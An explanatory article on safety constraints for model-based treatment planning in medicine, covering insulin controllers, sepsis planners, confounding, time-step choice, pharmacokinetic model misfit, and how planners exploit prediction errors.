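# Safety constraints for model-based planning systems in clinical decision-making

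## How a system plans treatment with a model of the patient

A model-based planning system in medicine predicts what each treatment option would do to the patient and chooses the one with the best predicted result. People with type 1 diabetes wear such systems every day as pumps that adjust insulin automatically. For sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, researchers have tested experimental planners only on old hospital records. Safety constraints are the rules and mechanisms that limit the harm when a prediction is wrong. They include dose limits, estimates of how far to trust the model, handover to a person, and the clinician's power to overrule the system. Each acts on a particular part of the planning process.

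### The parts of a planner

A planner starts from a patient state, a set of numbers that represents the patient's condition at one moment. In an insulin controller, the state covers glucose and the insulin on its way from the pump to the blood. In a sepsis planner, it covers blood pressure, kidney function, blood lactate and several dozen other readings. No instrument measures the whole state, so software has to infer part of it from what sensors or staff recorded. Which measurements they chose to record also gives information about the patient. *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of the field by Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 272 common laboratory tests in two hospitals. For 86 percent of those tests, whether a doctor ordered the test was statistically associated with survival, because doctors order tests when they suspect a change.

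At each step, the planner chooses from a list of actions, which are the available treatments. The patient model is usually a transition model, written $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$ given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. In clinical terms, this is a prognosis that depends on the treatment. Repeatedly feeding the model's output back in as its next input produces a simulated course of illness, called a rollout.

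The objective turns a simulated course into a single number, so that the planner can rank one course against another. The horizon fixes how many steps ahead it looks. Fan and colleagues give a general formula for the whole problem. With the present step counted as step 0, it comes to this:

$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1} \in A} \; E_p\Big[ r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}) \Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad P_p\big(c(s_k) > c_{\max}\big) \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } H$$

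- $H$ is the horizon, and $k$ numbers the steps on the way to it.
- $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ is a whole sequence of treatments, one for each step up to the horizon. The $\max$ in front means that the planner looks for the sequence that makes the following quantity largest.
- $A$ is the set of permitted treatments. The planner never considers anything outside it.
- $p$ is the patient model, which its builders fitted to data. $E_p$ is the average over all the futures which that model generates, and $P_p$ is a probability worked out from the same futures.
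- $r(s_k, a_k)$ is the reward, the score for giving treatment $a_k$ in state $s_k$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward eighteen steps away still counts for about 83 percent of its value.
- $c(s_k)$ is some quantity that must not climb too high, such as the toxicity of a drug. $c_{\max}$ is its ceiling, and $\delta$ is the probability of a breach that the designers will tolerate.

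A limit can enter this formula in three places. A hard limit shrinks $A$, and a chance limit is the condition on the right. A penalty lowers $r$, so a large enough predicted benefit can outweigh it. The choice between them matters most when the patient model is wrong. The planner computes both the average and the probability from $p$, so any guarantee based on them is, as Fan and colleagues point out, only as reliable as the model in the region the planner explores. A fixed dose ceiling still holds when the model is wrong because it doesn't depend on a prediction.

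A controller can solve this problem again for the patient at every step, as insulin controllers do. Alternatively, a computer can work out the best action for every possible state in advance and store the answers as a policy, which assigns a treatment to each state. The best-known sepsis planner works this way.

### One cycle of an insulin controller

In model predictive control, a system plans over a short horizon, carries out only the first step, then takes a new measurement and plans again. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Naik, Manzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller from the University of Bern in enough detail to follow a full cycle.

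1. A sensor reports the wearer's glucose. Current sensors do this every one to five minutes.
2. The controller estimates the patient state. Its patient model, the Hovorka model, is a set of equations for ten quantities, among them the insulin still waiting under the skin, the insulin in the blood and the carbohydrate still in the gut. The sensor measures none of these. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model's prediction with a noisy measurement, compares the glucose that the model predicted with the glucose that the sensor found and corrects all ten estimates accordingly.
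3. From that state the model predicts glucose over the next twelve steps under a given series of insulin doses. The Hovorka equations are curved and awkward to optimise, so the controller replaces them with a straight-line approximation around the present state and draws a new one at each reading.
4. The controller chooses. For every series of doses the objective adds up the squared distance between predicted glucose and a target of 120 mg/dL, plus a cost for changing the dose from one step to the next. The smallest total wins, within bounds on each dose that depend on the glucose reading and on the insulin still active from earlier doses.
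5. The pump delivers the first dose of the winning series. The controller discards the other eleven.
6. The next reading arrives and the cycle starts again.

In step 4, the linear model and squared penalties form a quadratic programme. Standard solvers find its best answer directly, without trying one dose after another, so a small device can repeat the calculation at every reading.

The planner computes twelve doses and uses only one because insulin acts slowly and the model can be wrong. In the Hovorka model, the standard time constant for the absorption of insulin from under the skin is 55 minutes. A planner that looked only as far as the next reading would therefore predict almost no effect from the dose it was about to give, and would have no basis for limiting that dose. Planning again at each reading corrects for whatever the model missed, such as a larger lunch than the wearer reported.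 This corrects an underdose more easily than an overdose, because the controller can give more insulin but the pump cannot take it back.

The Bern team fitted the model to each user with seven days of data, adjusting six parameters and leaving the rest at standard population values. In this hybrid design, the controller sets background insulin automatically, but the wearer still announces meals. A separate module outside the planner then calculates the meal dose as carbohydrate divided by a personal ratio, plus a correction for current glucose, minus insulin already active.

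Naik and colleagues tested this approach on ten simulated adults and call it a proof of concept. In the easiest scenario, with accurate carbohydrate counts and meals announced on time, the virtual patients spent an average of 92 percent of the time in the target glucose range. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator they used, UVA/Padova, in place of animal trials for early testing of such controllers. How well insulin systems work in real patients still has to be measured in clinical trials.

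### A transition table for sepsis

A planner has much less to work with in sepsis, because there is no agreed set of equations for how a septic patient responds to treatment. Clinicians give intravenous fluid to restore blood pressure and, if that fails, vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. How much of each to give is also still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which puts the hospital mortality of septic shock at over 40 percent.

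Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their patient model from records alone. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and divided each record, covering up to three days around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour blocks of 48 variables. The k-means clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar readings, and the group number became the patient state. Two further states represented death and discharge. The grouping is a strong simplification because the planner cannot distinguish between patients in the same group.

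The team divided the doses of each drug into five levels: none, and four bands containing equal numbers of doses. This gives 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor, which are the model's actions. The transition model is a table of probabilities calculated from counts. For example, if clinicians gave a certain combination forty times to patients in state 300, and ten of those patients were in state 310 four hours later, the table lists a probability of 0.25 for that move.

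The objective assigned plus 100 if the patient lived and minus 100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a late death counted nearly as much as an early one. The computer used policy iteration to find the best policy. It started with a random policy and used the table to calculate the average return from each state under that policy. It then switched every state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeated both steps until the policy stopped changing. The final policy called for less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given.

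Counting transitions gives reliable estimates only where the records contain enough of them. The training records held roughly 200,000 four-hour steps (13,666 admissions at about fourteen steps each), spread over 18,750 pairs of state and action. That is about ten observations per pair on average, and far fewer for unusual treatments. The team therefore dropped transitions seen fewer than five times and limited the planner to actions that clinicians took fairly often, though this standard was loose. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the team's reply to critics, reported that more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, 5 percent or fewer had received it.

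The same reply reports a check on the table. The team used it to generate 2.5 million simulated patients, treated as clinicians had treated the real ones. Of these, 22.47 percent died, compared with 22.5 percent in the records. This close match covers only the average outcome under the clinicians' usual treatment. A planner is meant to depart from that treatment, so it matters more how well the table predicts the effects of treatments that clinicians seldom chose, which this check did not test.

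The computer finishes planning when it solves the table. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the software then assigns each patient to one of the 750 states every four hours and looks up a suggested dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor. By contrast, an insulin controller goes through a dozen or more planning cycles an hour when its sensor reports every five minutes or faster. In the 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the four-hour step "quite coarse", a compromise between the data they had and the speed at which patients change.

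### Learned world models

A neural network can replace the table and remove the need for the 750 groups. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, described each patient by 198 numbers covering the current four-hour block and the three before it, and trained networks to predict how those numbers would change over the next block. They chose a simpler network over the one with the lowest average error, which predicted the later part of a stay very well but the beginning poorly. They then copied the clinicians' policy and improved it in small steps on simulated stays of ten blocks, or forty hours. The simulated stays followed the real ones for some patients but not for others, and became less accurate the longer they ran.

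Since then the idea has grown into the medical world model. In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned internal simulator that a system uses to try out actions before taking them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, define the medical version by the same transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and divide the work into building the patient state, modelling how it changes, and supporting the choice of treatment. The main change is in the state, which is now often latent. A latent state is a compact code that the network learns from lab values, notes or images, and clinicians cannot read it as blood pressure or lactate.

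Many of these systems simulate patients but do not plan treatment. Fan and colleagues distinguish four levels of capability. A model at the first level forecasts the patient's course under usual care, one at the second forecasts it under a specified treatment, one at the third compares treatments, and one at the fourth plans treatment. EHRWorld generates the course of a hospital stay from medications and procedures, and PatientWM predicts each next state from the history of states and treatments. Both reach the second level, so they model the patient but lack a planner.

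In SepsisAgent, a language model proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor, a learned patient model simulates their effect, and the language model revises its proposal. SepsisAgent's developers report a higher estimated value and fewer unsafe actions on recorded sepsis cases. Fan and colleagues stress that these are retrospective estimates.

At this scale, it is even unclear what counts as a single action. An audit of 945,707 patient-hours, cited in the same review, found that some components of treatment, such as the settings of a dialysis circuit, always occur together. Changing a single ventilator setting in the input also changed the predicted next state less than substituting the complete configuration from a comparable patient. A planner that searches over single settings may therefore compare treatments that nobody has ever given.

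### Risk scores and model-free learning

Hospitals already use a lot of predictive software. A risk score, for example, uses the patient's history to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death within a month. Its inputs may well include treatment, but it cannot simulate how the patient's condition would change under different treatments. A clinician can see from a high score that the patient is in danger, but not which treatment would help.

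Model-free reinforcement learning also recommends treatments, and people easily confuse it with planning because both produce a policy. A model-free method learns a value for each treatment in each state without learning to predict how the patient's state will change. After every recorded step, it moves the stored value towards the reward that followed plus the value of the patient's new state. With enough steps, the values settle. Komorowski and colleagues used both approaches in one project, scoring what clinicians had actually done with a model-free method of this sort and using the transition table to find a better policy. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* lists several model-free systems for sepsis and one hybrid that switches between a model-based and a model-free policy according to the patient's state.

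A clinician can inspect the patient's course as a planner simulates it, and a safety limit can refer to that course, for instance by ruling out any dose that makes a dangerous blood pressure too likely. Liu and colleagues note that a model-free policy need not expose any prediction of the future. If it exposes none, limits on the dose itself still work, but limits on predicted states cannot be applied.

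Some insulin pumps have no patient model either. Early systems mostly used proportional-integral-derivative control, which reacts to glucose by setting the dose from its current distance to the target, the accumulated distance over time and the rate of change.

### Three levels of authority

The harm a bad plan can do depends on who carries it out. A planning system can display a recommendation and leave a clinician to decide and write the order. It can prepare the treatment but wait for a person to confirm before anything reaches the patient. Or it can act alone, which engineers call a closed loop.

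Komorowski and colleagues intended the AI Clinician to give advice. In their 2019 reply, they described it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and were surprised that critics had read it as one. A single device can have more autonomy over some actions than others. Hybrid insulin systems adjust background insulin and correct high glucose on their own, but their meal doses are closer to requiring approval, since the module calculates nothing until the wearer announces a meal.

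The pace of the disease affects whether a clinician can review every decision. A planner that works in four-hour steps makes six recommendations a day, and a clinician can look at each. An insulin controller that plans every five minutes makes 288, many of them while the wearer is asleep. No one can approve each dose, so the device's built-in limits have to replace the check that a second person would make on a ward.

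### How far the field has come

Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records. Fourteen studies met their strict definition of a medical world model, which required testing a learned model of how the state of a patient or procedure changes over time. Forecasts of a single outcome did not count. More than half of the fourteen were available as preprints. The reviewers write that most studies in the wider field are retrospective, task-specific or preclinical.

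The number of treatment planners among the fourteen studies may be even smaller, because a study could meet the definition by learning how states evolve without ever comparing two treatments, and the field includes models that guide an ultrasound probe or predict surgical video. The count is also incomplete. The reviewers did not set out to conduct a systematic review, software did much of the screening, and several recent systems that they discuss, including SepsisAgent and PatientWM, are not among the fourteen. The search terms centred on world models and related phrases, and the definition required learned dynamics, so the review would have missed most insulin controllers built on physiological equations, which are the planners that patients actually wear.

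## Ways the patient model can be wrong

A patient model can predict badly for several reasons, and more data fixes only some of them. Misspecification is a mismatch between the model and the patient that more data of the same kind would not remove. If the model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will rise and it falls, the error could come from misspecification or chance, and only results from many patients can show which.

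### Misspecification, random error and too little data

Too little data makes the model's probabilities imprecise, and more records reduce this error. In the sepsis transition table, the probability of 0.25 from the earlier example was estimated from only 40 patients, so its standard error is about 0.07. With 4,000 patients, the standard error would be about 0.007.

Random error remains because patients differ in ways that no model captures. *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data* describes a model of an antibiotic, fitted to critically ill women and then checked on separate data. The model is imprecise for individuals but roughly right about the group. Before any blood test, the median size of its error was just under 33.4 percent, but the errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the median signed error was below 5.2 percent. One blood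 test brought the typical size of the error below 19.1 percent.

A misspecified model usually errs in a consistent direction for some group of patients. *Impact of Inaccurate Documentation of Sampling and Infusion Time* shows how random error in the data can cause such a bias. The models estimated the share of time that the antibiotic meropenem stays above the concentration needed to stop the bacteria. When the recorded times of blood samples were wrong by a random amount, typically half an hour, a sound model made large errors in 23 percent of cases instead of 11 percent, but showed no bias. A model fitted to samples with inaccurately recorded times consistently underestimated the share in patients whose true value was above 0.7.

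### Hidden confounding

Hidden confounding arises when something missing from the record influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For example, 1,000 patients might have identical records, although half are sicker in a way that only the clinician at the bedside can see. A drug helps both groups, cutting deaths from 50 to 40 percent in the sicker half and from 10 to 8 percent in the other half. Clinicians give it to 80 percent of the sicker patients and 20 percent of the rest.

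| | Sicker half | Other half | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 160 of 400 died | 8 of 100 died | 168 of 500 died (33.6%) |
| Did not receive it | 50 of 100 died | 40 of 400 died | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

The records lack the two middle columns and show almost twice as many deaths with the drug as without it. A planner that learns from them therefore withholds the drug from everyone and predicts that 18 percent will die. In fact, 300 patients (30 percent) die. Treating everyone would have led to 240 deaths (24 percent). The clinicians' practice led to 258, so the planner does worse than they did.

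The error comes from a weighted average with the wrong weights. If $z$ stands for the hidden severity, the records give

$$p(\text{death} \mid s, a) = \sum_z p(\text{death} \mid s, a, z)\; p(z \mid s, a)$$

The last term is the mix of severities among the patients who received treatment $a$. For the drug, that mix is 80 percent sicker patients and 20 percent others, which gives $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.336$. A planner deciding for the next patient needs the mix among all patients in that state, $p(z \mid s)$, which is half and half and gives 0.24. More records from the same clinicians would make the estimate of 0.336 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.24.

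In sepsis, a clinician who sees a patient deteriorating may start a vasopressor before the recorded readings change. A table that omits what the clinician saw attributes some of the later deaths to the vasopressor.

### Correcting a confounded model

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) tried to correct a model for an unrecorded confounder. They tested the method on a synthetic nine-hour intensive-care task. The patient is stable, borderline, deteriorating or critical, and the doctor chooses standard care, moderate escalation or aggressive escalation. Each patient has a fixed risk profile, low or high, that the doctor can see but the dataset omits. This profile affects the choice of treatment, the course of the illness and the reward.

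The correction uses the patient's previous and current readings as proxies for the hidden quantity, since both carry information about it. For example, a patient who stays critical after aggressive treatment is more likely to be high-risk. The method tabulates how each reading depends on the previous one under each treatment, then inverts those tables to calculate what the average reward would be if treatment depended only on the recorded state.

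Venkatesh and Malikopoulos compared the corrected model with a naive one that averaged the data. They measured error as the total difference between the predicted and true share of patients in each of the four states. The naive model fitted the next step well, but its error grew quickly over further steps and stayed large. The corrected model had a smaller error from the second step onwards. They plot these errors but don't give the numbers. The policy learned with the corrected model earned about 1.4 percent more reward over 1,000 simulated episodes. They give no margin of error for this small gain.

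The correction needs strong assumptions. It requires an extra reading that can stand in for the patient's hidden starting condition. The hidden factor must also persist, because earlier readings carry no information about a factor that changes independently at every step. Frailty would qualify, but a clinician's passing impression would not. Finally, the tables must be invertible, including one that links the previous reading to the full state, which includes the hidden factor. Only a square table can be invertible, so there must be as many possible readings as full states. The synthetic task has four possible readings and eight full states (four conditions times two risk profiles), so even this task cannot meet the requirement as written.

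The method also corrects only the reward. The transition model still averages over whichever patients the clinicians selected for each treatment. The AI Clinician represents death as a state that patients move into, so the bias in the example above would affect its transition probabilities, which the method does not correct.

### Missing state variables

Omitting a variable from the model can cause harm even when that variable had no influence on the choice of treatment. Suppose the clinicians in the example had given the drug without regard to severity. Mortality in the records would then be 24 percent with the drug and 30 percent without it, and the planner would correctly estimate a benefit of 6 percentage points. But this is the average of a 10-point benefit for the sicker half of patients and a 2-point benefit for the other half. If side effects did as much harm as 4 extra points of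 mortality, treating everyone would look worthwhile, although the less sick half would be better off without the drug.

Witta and Wicha (2026), in *Evaluation of a model averaging algorithm for model-informed precision dosing*, cite a clinical case involving posaconazole, an antifungal drug. Huang and colleagues compared models that account for proton pump inhibitors, which suppress stomach acid, with models that ignore them. The models that ignored them performed worse overall and tended to predict concentrations that were too high. A clinician who relied on such a prediction would give too little of the drug. The models that included them predicted better, but their predictions were consistently too low, so something else in those models was also wrong.

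A missing variable also makes the patient's history relevant to predictions over several steps. Two patients may share one of the AI Clinician's 750 states even though one has just arrived and the other has not responded to two rounds of fluid. The table gives both the same chance of improving if given fluid next. Raghu and colleagues reduced this problem by including the three preceding blocks in the patient state, but that helps only if the recorded history reflects the missing variable.

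### The wrong time step

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning methods are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore divide each record into equal blocks of time, which they call binning or temporal resampling. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from patient data and found that 43 used resampled records.

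In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips, staff who raised the insulin after a high glucose reading did so a median of 14 minutes later. Suppose glucose spikes at 10:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:24. With one-hour blocks, the recommended procedure pairs the insulin given between 10:00 and 11:00 with the glucose from 9:00 to 10:00, so that no reading taken after the treatment counts as a reason for it. But the 10:10 spike falls in the same block as the extra insulin, so it appears in the data as a result of that insulin. A model fitted to such records could learn that insulin raises glucose.

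This reversal occurred in more than 70 percent of the pairs of glucose reading and insulin change, and longer blocks made it more common. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose, because a low followed by a high can average to a normal value.

Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They modified the UVA/Padova simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from 10 minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect algorithm stood in for the clinician and produced the training records. The team trained three learning methods on four versions of these records: unprocessed, filled in so that there was a decision every 10 minutes, and averaged into two-hour or four-hour blocks. They tested the results on six virtual patients held out of training.

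The three methods performed best when trained on the unprocessed records, and their performance fell as the blocks grew longer. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than when trained on unprocessed records. Off-policy evaluation on the binned records did not reveal the problem, as it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator.

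The trial covered only model-free methods, so the size of the effect on planners is unknown, but a transition table would still include the same reversed pairs. The four-hour blocks were a harsh test, because decisions in the simulator averaged about 65 minutes apart and each block merged three or four of them. The random timing was also artificial, since clinicians act sooner when a patient is getting worse.

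The AI Clinician's four-hour step has become a convention in research on sepsis. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 studies, ten of which used only that step. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, with a model-free method that avoids treatments clinicians rarely chose. The score was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the value of a policy reads as an estimated percentage of survivors. Clinicians scored 94.1. To make the comparison fair, Sun and Tang converted each policy's actions so that they could evaluate it on records cut into every step size. Two of those evaluations gave these results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

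| Step of the policy | Estimated survival, one-hour records | Estimated survival, four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) |

The highest value in the table, 97.6, is also the least reliable, because it depends on the equivalent of only 26 stays. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the preference is weak. The intervals overlap heavily, and the ranking changed when the training used a neural network instead of a nearest-neighbour method to estimate the clinicians' behaviour. The estimates also come from retrospective evaluation of binned records, which was too optimistic in the simulated trial. The study gives good reason to test the choice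 of time step, but little reason to expect that a shorter one would save more patients.

### Wrong equations and wrong populations

Software that sets drug doses allows a more direct check of the patient model, because a laboratory can measure the drug concentration that the model predicted. This method, called model-informed precision dosing, starts from a population model, a set of equations for how a drug's concentration in the blood rises and falls. The model includes typical values for the volume through which the drug spreads and for clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. It also includes how much these values vary between people. The software predicts the concentrations that different doses would produce and suggests the dose that best meets a target.

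After a blood test, the software adjusts the typical values to the patient and plans again. In simplified form, it looks for the personal deviation $\eta$ that makes this sum smallest:

$$\sum_j \frac{\big(C_j - \hat{C}_j(\eta)\big)^2}{\sigma^2} \;+\; w\,\frac{\eta^2}{\omega^2}$$

Here $C_j$ is a measured concentration and $\hat{C}_j(\eta)$ is the prediction for a patient with deviation $\eta$. The first part grows as the predictions move away from the measurements, relative to the expected measurement error $\sigma$. The second part grows as the patient's values move away from the typical ones, relative to the usual spread between people $\omega$. The weight $w$ is normally 1. With only one or two blood tests, the second part pulls the estimate strongly towards the population, which helps if the patient belongs to that population and does harm otherwise.

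An error in the clearance estimate causes the same percentage error in the dose. Average exposure at steady state equals the dose per hour divided by the clearance, so the right dose is proportional to the clearance. If the software assumes 4 litres an hour for a patient who clears 8, it recommends half of what that patient needs.

Witta and Wicha simulated predicting drug concentrations with a model built for the wrong population. They built six models of an imaginary drug that differed only in typical clearance, which doubled from one model to the next, from 1 to 32 litres an hour. Each model generated 1,000 virtual patients. The researchers then used every model to predict concentrations after the sixth dose from two blood samples taken after the fourth. The model with the lowest clearance had a median error of 9.2 percent for its own patients and 113.2 percent for those with the highest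 clearance. On the researchers' error scale, 113 percent corresponds to a prediction about 3.6 times the measured value. Errors for the model with the highest clearance ranged only from 9.6 to 23.1 percent. Giving the models the wrong spread between patients, instead of the wrong typical clearance, had little effect on the errors.

The model's equations can also be wrong. *Bayesian model-guided antimicrobial therapy in pediatrics* gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that moves slowly from the blood into the tissues and is best described by a model with two linked compartments. Many published models use only one, because the studies took too few blood samples per patient to detect the second. But a more complex model isn't always safer. When Witta and Wicha applied two-compartment models to patients simulated with one compartment, the errors were consistently larger than when they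 applied one-compartment models to patients simulated with two.

Studies of this kind usually report errors in concentration and seldom errors in dose. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* cites a comparison of 31 models in which the calculated attainment of the exposure target differed more than threefold between models, enough to change dosing decisions. *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing* reports doses for four young children after liver transplants. In one child, the model predicted 2.7 ng/mL of tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection, and the laboratory measured 7.5. Blood tests led to dose changes for three of the four children, ranging from a 60 percent cut to a 29 percent increase. These children came from the population the model described, so the changes may reflect ordinary differences between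 patients. They still indicate how far off a dose can be before the first blood test.

### Choosing or averaging published models

One remedy is to use a model built from patients similar to the one being treated. *Population Pharmacokinetic Models of Voriconazole in Pediatric Patients*, a review of models for another antifungal drug, recommends matching age, weight, disease and the form in which the patient takes the drug, and warns against preferring a model because it is more complex. Sometimes no published model fits. Witta and Wicha cite an evaluation by Yang and colleagues in which all 14 available models of meropenem failed for critically ill patients in China. *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations* tested a tool that picks a model according to the patient's characteristics. In 67 treatment episodes set aside for validation, the tool's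 average error was 28.4 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for the single best model, but its predictions were slightly more biased.

Model averaging avoids the choice by using several models at once. Each model first fits the patient's blood tests. The software then gives model $i$ the weight

$$W_i = \frac{e^{-0.5\,F_i}}{\sum_n e^{-0.5\,F_n}}$$

where $F_i$ measures how badly the model fits, for instance by the sum of its squared errors. With two models whose misfits are 1 and 3, the weights come to 0.73 and 0.27. The final prediction is the weighted average of the individual ones, and the weights change with each new blood test.

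In the simulation by Witta and Wicha, averaging all six models gave a median error between 9.5 and 9.8 percent, about the same as a new model fitted to the whole mixed population. Averaging only the two most extreme models worked nearly as well, because one predicted too high and the other too low, so their errors cancelled. When all the models err in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and the average approaches the best model and keeps its bias. This form of averaging also doesn't protect the first dose, because every model has the same weight until there is a blood test.

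### Changes after training, and how to detect a misfit

A model that was right when researchers built it can become wrong when the patients or the treatment change. In the confounding example, suppose clinicians adopt a new guideline and treat both halves equally often. Deaths among treated patients fall from 33.6 to 24 percent, although the drug works as before. A table fitted to the older records would now be wrong even for patients whom clinicians treat in the usual way, because it reflects how often clinicians used to treat each half as well as the effects of the drug.

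*Comparing two-sample log-linear exposure estimation with Bayesian model-informed precision dosing of tobramycin* (Tong, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such a change in 50 adults with cystic fibrosis. It compared two published models of the antibiotic tobramycin with a conventional calculation that draws a curve through two of the patient's blood samples. The models predicted peak concentrations to within 20 percent in 51 and 47 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the conventional calculation. The models did slightly better for the low concentrations before the next dose. Both models were more than ten years old and were based on patients in Australia and Europe who had received several smaller doses, whereas clinicians now give a higher daily dose. The conventional calculation uses simpler equations than tobramycin calls for, but it takes all its values from the patient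 and so does not depend on an outdated population. Some of the researchers work for InsightRX, whose dosing software held the data, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the models' poor results for peaks.

One response to a misfit is to flatten the prior, which means lowering the weight $w$ in the formula above so that the patient's blood tests count for more. With $w = 0.1$, the two models predicted 71 and 78 percent of peaks correctly. In simulations where Tong and colleagues deliberately used the wrong model to estimate exposure, a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy from 45 to 48 percent in one case and lowered it from 56 to 52 percent in the other. *Recommended approaches for integration of population pharmacokinetic modelling with precision dosing* suggests flattening for patients at or beyond the edge of the model's original population. It warns that the estimate may then follow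 errors in individual blood tests too closely, and advises taking more samples to check the estimate.

To detect a misfit, the software can compare each new measurement with the earlier prediction and divide the difference by the spread the model expects. A single large value may only mean that someone wrote down the wrong sampling time. A series of differences in the same direction, especially across many patients, points to misspecification. Tong and colleagues used such a measure to exclude six treatment courses as outliers, so their results omit some of the worst misfits. When a misfit affects a whole hospital, the lasting remedy is to refit the model to local patients. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* cites a study in which continual refitting reduced prediction errors for children by 2 to 13 percent compared with earlier models.

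This kind of detection works only where a measurement can contradict the prediction. The confounded model in the earlier example would pass every such test on new records from the same clinicians. It would predict 33.6 percent deaths with the drug and 18 percent without, and both figures would be correct as long as the clinicians kept choosing who received the drug.

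## Why planning magnifies a model's errors and hides them from evaluation

A planner searches a patient model's predictions for the treatment that looks best, so it tends to pick treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. An error that would do little harm in a forecast can then determine which treatment the patient receives. Researchers mostly evaluate experimental planners on old patient records, and these evaluations can miss such errors because they rely on the same data or assumptions as the model.

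### Picking the best-looking treatment

Suppose that all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in the sepsis table would benefit a patient equally, and that the model's estimate for each is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error. The planner chooses the combination with the highest estimate, which on average is 1.97 standard deviations above the truth. With two options the excess would be 0.56, and with a hundred it would be 2.51. Planning three steps ahead with 25 actions at each step gives 15,625 candidate plans, and if their errors were independent, the chosen plan would look about 4 standard deviations better than it is.

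In practice, a model's errors are partly shared across treatments, which weakens the effect. A model that overrates every treatment by the same amount still ranks them correctly, and a planner will usually still choose a treatment that is far better than the rest. The danger is greatest when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose clinicians gave one treatment to 1,000 similar patients and 24 other treatments to ten patients each, and that true mortality is 22.5 percent with all of them. The estimate for the common treatment will be close to the truth. Each rare treatment has an 8 percent chance of showing no deaths among its ten patients, so there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of the 24 shows none. If so, a planner that ignores sample size chooses a treatment with no recorded deaths and predicts no risk of death.

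The overestimate also spreads, because a planner values a state by the best action available there, so overestimating one action raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it. Model-free methods have the same problem. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, Double DQN, which separates the choice of an action from the estimate of its value. If the two sets of estimates have independent errors, the chosen action's value is no longer inflated, but the patient may still receive a treatment that ranked highest by chance.

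### Errors that grow with the horizon

In a rollout, each prediction is based on the one before, so errors compound. If the model overstates some quantity by 5 percent at every step, and each prediction is proportional to the last, the twelfth prediction is $1.05^{12} \approx 1.80$ times the correct value, or 80 percent too high. In a transition table, an error moves a simulated patient to the wrong state. If the table misplaces 5 percent of simulated patients at each step, only $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$, or 54 percent, follow a correct course through all twelve steps.

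Errors do not always grow this way. Some quantities return to a stable level, which shrinks earlier errors. An insulin controller also measures and plans again after each dose, so an error at the twelfth step of the plan matters only to the extent that it changes the first dose. Rollouts used to train or test a policy have no new measurements to correct them.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, measured how prediction error grows in a learned patient simulator, which they call a digital twin. The mean squared error rose from 0.00045 one step ahead to 0.00597 five steps ahead. Its square root, which reflects the typical size of an error, grew by a factor of about 3.6.

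### Moving patients outside the records

A new policy also changes which patient states the model has to predict. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, distinguishes whether a model remains accurate in a new population from the harder question of whether it remains accurate in the states patients reach once the policy has changed their treatment. Even when patients start in states like those in the model's training data, the policy's treatment choices can lead them to states that the data doesn't cover.

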